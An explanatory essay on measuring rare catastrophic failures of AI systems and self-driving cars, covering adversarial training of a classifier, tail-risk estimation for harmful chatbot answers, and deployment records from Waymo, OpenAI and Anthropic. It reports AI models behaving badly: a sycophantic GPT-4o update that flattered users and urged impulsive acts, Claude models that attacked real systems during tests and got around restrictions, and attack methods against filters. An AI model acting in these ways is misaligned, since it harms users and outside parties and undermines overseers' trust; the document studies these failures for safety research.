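Paul Christiano, who posed the problem of learning with catastrophes, also proposed an early attempt to solve a version of it for language models. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues carried it out at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model had to add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without introducing an injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each proposed sentence was to introduce an injury and blocked the sentence if the estimate was too high. Any sentence that introduced an injury and got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe, serving as a harmless stand-in for a real one.

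The researchers first trained the classifier on labeled fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote examples that involved injury but that the classifier rated as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included the successful attacks.

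They also made the filter as strict as they could without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories. The final version blocked any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This rejected about a quarter of harmless examples, but the story model could generate another sentence.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious examples missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
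| Average time to find a new failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Attackers needed about twice as long to find a failure, while the measured failure rate on ordinary text did not change. One reason is that the ordinary test was too small to detect an improvement. It contained 100,033 examples but only two misses, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%, and the true rate could have fallen by a factor of ten without clearly changing the count. The strict threshold had also already removed nearly all the failures in ordinary text, and Ziegler and colleagues credit it with much of the filter's reliability.

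The two measures also weight the same failure differently, since its effect on the ordinary failure rate depends on how often the story model produces it, while its effect under attack depends on how easily an attacker can find it. One attack on the first classifier described a character's hurt hand and then had someone remark that it was his only one. Training on such examples makes an attacker's work harder, but it hardly affects the ordinary failure rate if the story model almost never writes them.

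Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well against the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses were probably there from the start. The search times also depend on who is searching. With the same tool, the researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did.

A user of the filter cares about the share of *accepted* sentences that are injurious. The final classifier accepted about 74,000 of the test examples, including the two injurious ones it missed, which gives a rate of about one in 37,000, with a 95% upper bound of about one in 12,000. Ziegler and colleagues recognized that random sampling was too expensive to measure classifiers this reliable and suggested rare-event methods instead.

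### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

A chatbot picks its words at random, so it can refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random choices, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

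An automated judge labeled the answers, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than that, at least on that model's answers.

To reduce the number of samples needed, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from a deliberately unsafe version of each model, made by adding a vector to its internal activations to make refusals less likely. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

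The estimates also varied greatly with wording. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A low failure rate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a low rate for other prompts with the same meaning.

Much rarer events require a better substitute model. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of the original model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original. The penalty matters because training tends to make a few easily found versions of the event very common and neglect the others. If the copy almost never produces a version that accounts for much of the original model's risk, most samples will miss it and give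 an estimate that is too low, while the few that include it will give it an enormous weight.

Their tests covered more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events in which specified tokens appeared, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for retraining. With GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. At that accuracy, an estimate of one in 100 million is consistent with a true probability anywhere from about one in 6 million to one in 1.6 billion. The estimate is still far more informative than 128 ordinary samples, which would almost certainly contain no such event.

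### Rare prompts

The risk can also come from rare prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the simplest version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random text to very small language models and compared methods for estimating how often a particular token would be the most probable next one. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using about 4.3 billion samples, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

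Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce a rare token, while *activation extrapolation* needs no such input. The main extrapolation method splits the model's internal activations on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases. In a comparison of the two approaches, importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling.

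Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop extrapolation. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produced a chosen output, but it would be easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random. Engineers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate depends on finding inputs that produce the bad output. Training against an estimate from extrapolation could also reduce failures that no search can find.

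Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which engineers would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their own method had less bias than extrapolation, but it scored worse when they heavily penalized underestimates, which may be more dangerous than overestimates for a catastrophic failure.

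Parulekar and Liu's method uses *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It keeps the samples closest to failure, generates variations of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the samples pass each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models the researchers can only query, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated how often these two models write excessively long answers, using as few as 200 queries. The prompts were sequences of tokens generated from random numbers, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often users would see the behavior.

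### Extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk from prompts that a test is too small to contain. For each test prompt, they calculate the probability p that the model shows a given behavior, and convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores,

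log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. It fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting Q(n) back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ of producing fatal advice, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The line through these two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −27.9. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of the riskiest prompt's forecast probability by three-quarters, from −8 to −6 to −4.5 and so on. The forecast is about 0.3% for the riskiest of a million prompts and about 9% for the riskiest of a billion, although no test prompt came close to either figure.

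Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, because a single run of the model gives it exactly. With 900 test prompts, 86% of the forecasts for 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders) for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

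These forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, and the test prompts came from the same distribution as the later ones. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would cover a million times as many.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast assumes the line stays straight far beyond the highest test score and the test includes the kinds of prompts that will be riskiest in use. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. Their forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

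One of their experiments shows how the second assumption can fail. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts contained an especially effective attack. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of including none of these attacks, in which case the line described only the weaker ones. A deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of including at least one.

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model to make the forecast more accurate. In the password task, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. But a more accurate forecast does not necessarily mean a safer model. When they left out a safeguard and kept the same split between test and deployment prompts throughout training, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

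### What a clean result rules out

A failure found by a search is confirmed once someone has checked the episode. If it happened under conditions that can occur in use, it shows that an almost-sure constraint does not hold. The search does not show how often the failure will happen, and Jones and colleagues warn that optimized searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice.

A test that finds no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound depends on the judge. If the judge recognizes a share s of all failures, the bound after n clean episodes is 3/(sn). With a judge that misses half of all failures, 3 million clean episodes show a rate of at most two in a million. If the judge never recognizes a certain kind of failure, no number of clean episodes can bound how often it occurs.

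The bound also depends on the tested distribution. If no episode is more than r times as likely in use as it was in the test, the failure rate in use is at most 3r/n. A prompt that was one in a million during testing can become one in a thousand after people share it online. Then r is at least 1,000, and the bound for a test of 3 million prompts rises from one in a million to at least one in a thousand. If people start using prompts that the test could never have produced, r is infinite and the test gives no bound.

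## Records of deployed vehicles and chat systems

Records of deployed systems come from real roads and real users, so they don't depend on how well a test reproduces real conditions. But nobody controls the conditions, and a failure enters the record only if somebody notices and reports it. Waymo, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published averages that look good, along with accounts of behavior they considered unacceptable.

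### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The two columns of counts are calculated from Waymo's published crash reductions.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers |
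|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |

Three serious crashes are a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for such a count reaches only to about 9, so chance does not explain the gap between 3 and 58. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, found that the cars had a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles.

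The human benchmark covers everybody who drives in these areas, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Engineers training a car by imitation would normally choose a sober, attentive demonstrator, so "safer than the average driver" is a lower standard than "as safe as the demonstrator". The benchmark also leaves out freeways and doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

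The 82% reduction in injury crashes is an average over very different types of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half of all its injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so some are crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

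### Stopped school buses

These figures count only crashes, so they leave out a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped, because children may be crossing.

Waymo described a failure of this kind in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's software already had features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

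The first known case happened on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analyzing a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix on every affected car between November 5 and 17. The recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of no collisions and of 12 related citations, all from before the rollout ended.

The violations continued. In a November 24 email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA's Tanya Topka referred to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. By late January the district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified happened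 after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query, which is not a finding that the fix failed, will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin on January 12. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Theorems about learners that ask for help, such as those by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, limit risk only relative to the person who answers.

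Five other cars passed the bus during that stop. A policy trained to imitate those drivers would have learned to commit the same violation.

### Why fewer crashes do not settle the question

Waymo's mean could stay far better than the human mean even if its cars never stopped for school buses. If one illegal passing in 1,000 seriously injured a child, the 29 passings documented in Austin and Atlanta would add an expected 0.03 serious crashes, compared with the 55 that Waymo's cars avoided. The cars could also satisfy a chance constraint on all trips despite this defect. If they encounter a stopped school bus on one trip in 10,000 and illegally pass it every time, the violation rate over all trips is 0.01%, within the stricter of the two tolerances applied to the van in the first section.

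Preventing 55 serious crashes is a convincing reason to keep Waymo's fleet on the road, but it doesn't justify leaving the defect in place. The crash figures compare Waymo's software with human drivers, while the relevant comparison for the recall is with a version of the software that stays stopped for the bus. Engineers can fix the defect and keep the lower crash rate.

Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A suspension would have prevented the violations with certainty, but some passengers would have traveled in human-driven cars instead. Weighing the risk of violations against the risk of human driving requires the rate of violations per stopped bus, and the public records don't include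 how many stopped buses the cars encountered. The 23 violations in Austin would be a rate of 1% if the cars there encountered 2,300 stopped buses, but 0.1% if they encountered 23,000.

Rates per mile also understate the problem in the places where it occurred. Waymo's injury rate in Austin, 0.52 per million miles, implies about 11 injury crashes in all its driverless miles there through June 2026. The school district documented twice as many illegal passings in about half a school year. Unlike human drivers' violations, these are also correlated, because every recalled vehicle ran software with the same defect. A child who meets several Waymos on the way to school faces the same defect each time.

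For two other defects, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars drive, which makes the set of conditions in the worst-case constraint smaller. One NHTSA recall notice concerns cars that might slow down and then enter standing water on higher-speed roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a remedy. Another NHTSA notice concerns cars that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving as an interim measure.

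Some single episodes are hard to classify even when the facts are fairly clear. NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo hit a child near a Santa Monica elementary school during drop-off hours on January 23, 2026. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. This is one injury crash in the crash statistics, whether or not the car was driving suitably for a street with children and double-parked vehicles. Christiano's definition counts only bad decisions, so under it the classification depends on how the car was driving.

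### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly *sycophantic*, or inclined to please users at the expense of good advice. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

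OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with memory changes and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes give higher ratings to agreeable answers.

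Before release, the model generally did well on tests that used prepared questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

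A/B tests of this kind are poorly suited to finding rare harm. The approval rate is an average, so one disastrous answer in 10,000 hardly changes it. If the person who received that answer liked it, the rate even rises.

The update is only partly an example of a rare failure hidden by a good average. OpenAI described the model as noticeably more sycophantic and did not publish how often the dangerous answers occurred. The more common problem was that the average measured the wrong thing, because users' approval rose with flattery. A tail constraint, which limits the lowest-rated answers, would have had the same flaw if it used the same ratings, since the answers that most needed limiting could be among the best rated.

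OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release if qualitative evidence shows problems such as deception or unreliable behavior, even if A/B results look good. A few testers' observations can then outweigh a good average, much as one catastrophic transcript does in Christiano's problem.

### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

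OpenAI also tested an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. An automated grader judged whether the answers fully followed OpenAI's guidelines. The table gives the share of answers that did not, and compares the improvement on these tests with the improvement OpenAI estimated in actual use.

| Area | Weekly users affected | People per week, at 800 million users | Failures on hard tests, before and after | Reduction on tests | Reduction in use |
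|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 23%, 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 73%, 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, 3% | 94% | 80% |

The 9% error rate cannot be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million weekly cases were handled badly. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. For ordinary use, it published only a 65% reduction, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

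Small failure rates still matter because so many people use ChatGPT. If it mishandled 1% of these cases, assuming one case per person, 12,000 people a week would receive an inadequate answer. At 0.01%, 120 people would. An inadequate answer may not be catastrophic, since the guidelines also cover failures such as not suggesting professional help. The severity of these failures therefore varies enormously, and OpenAI did not publish a breakdown.

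In two of the three areas, failures fell by a larger proportion on the hard tests than in use, so results on selected cases may not show how much failures fall for users. The ratings are also uncertain, because clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addressed danger that becomes apparent only across several messages or conversations. A question that seems harmless on its own may mean something different if the user talked about suicide last week. A safety limit applied to each conversation separately would miss such cases. OpenAI has a model write short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use if a serious concern arises later. The notes work somewhat like the running budget in Sauté RL, because both add safety-relevant history to the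 state.

OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. It did not publish the share of responses that were safe before the update, or new estimates of how common these conversations are. If the 50% means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most two-thirds before the update, because it cannot exceed 100% now. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes, so the notes seem to have done little harm to average quality.

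### AI agents that attacked real systems

An agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software, can do damage even if no user follows its advice. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in released products. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

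Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this rate is almost useless for judging the danger. The relevant rate is the one among runs where the misconfiguration had given the models access to outside systems, the only runs where they could attack them. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. This suggests that the false instructions were not the whole explanation.

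Anthropic judged the actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide their actions. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Monitoring shows roughly how often less dramatic failures occur. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%, or fewer than 100 and fewer than two per million. In tests where researchers wrote the beginning of its output, the same model behaved destructively 18 to 25% of the time. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because the monitoring rates average over everything the model does, while the tests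 start from situations where it is already close to failing.

### Detection, disclosure and causes

Waymo must report any crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment to NHTSA, so its counts of serious crashes are probably close to complete. The school bus counts don't come from a similar reporting requirement. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing cars, but a district without cameras could have the same violations and no record of them. NHTSA opened its first investigation because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman asked whether the violations had been happening all along without Waymo catching them or acting on them. Waymo partly answered this question in its filing, where it said that the behavior began with the August release and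 that its own monitoring had found the first known case.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential. If that total includes the 12 citations from before the fix was complete, a majority after the fix would mean at least 13 more incidents.

Chat systems have the opposite problem, because false alarms can outnumber the real cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of all other messages would produce about as many false alarms as there are real cases. A detector that required stronger evidence would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger. The published rate can therefore change when OpenAI adjusts the detector, even if its users do not change.

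None of these records isolates the effect of training on an average. Waymo has experimented with imitation learning, but in its filing it attributes the school bus failures to an interaction between a yielding feature and a new prediction method, and a person's wrong answer led to the January failure. Anthropic's incidents required a misconfigured test. The GPT-4o update comes closest, because OpenAI identified the reward from user ratings as a likely contributor, but the company also changed memory and training data in the same release.
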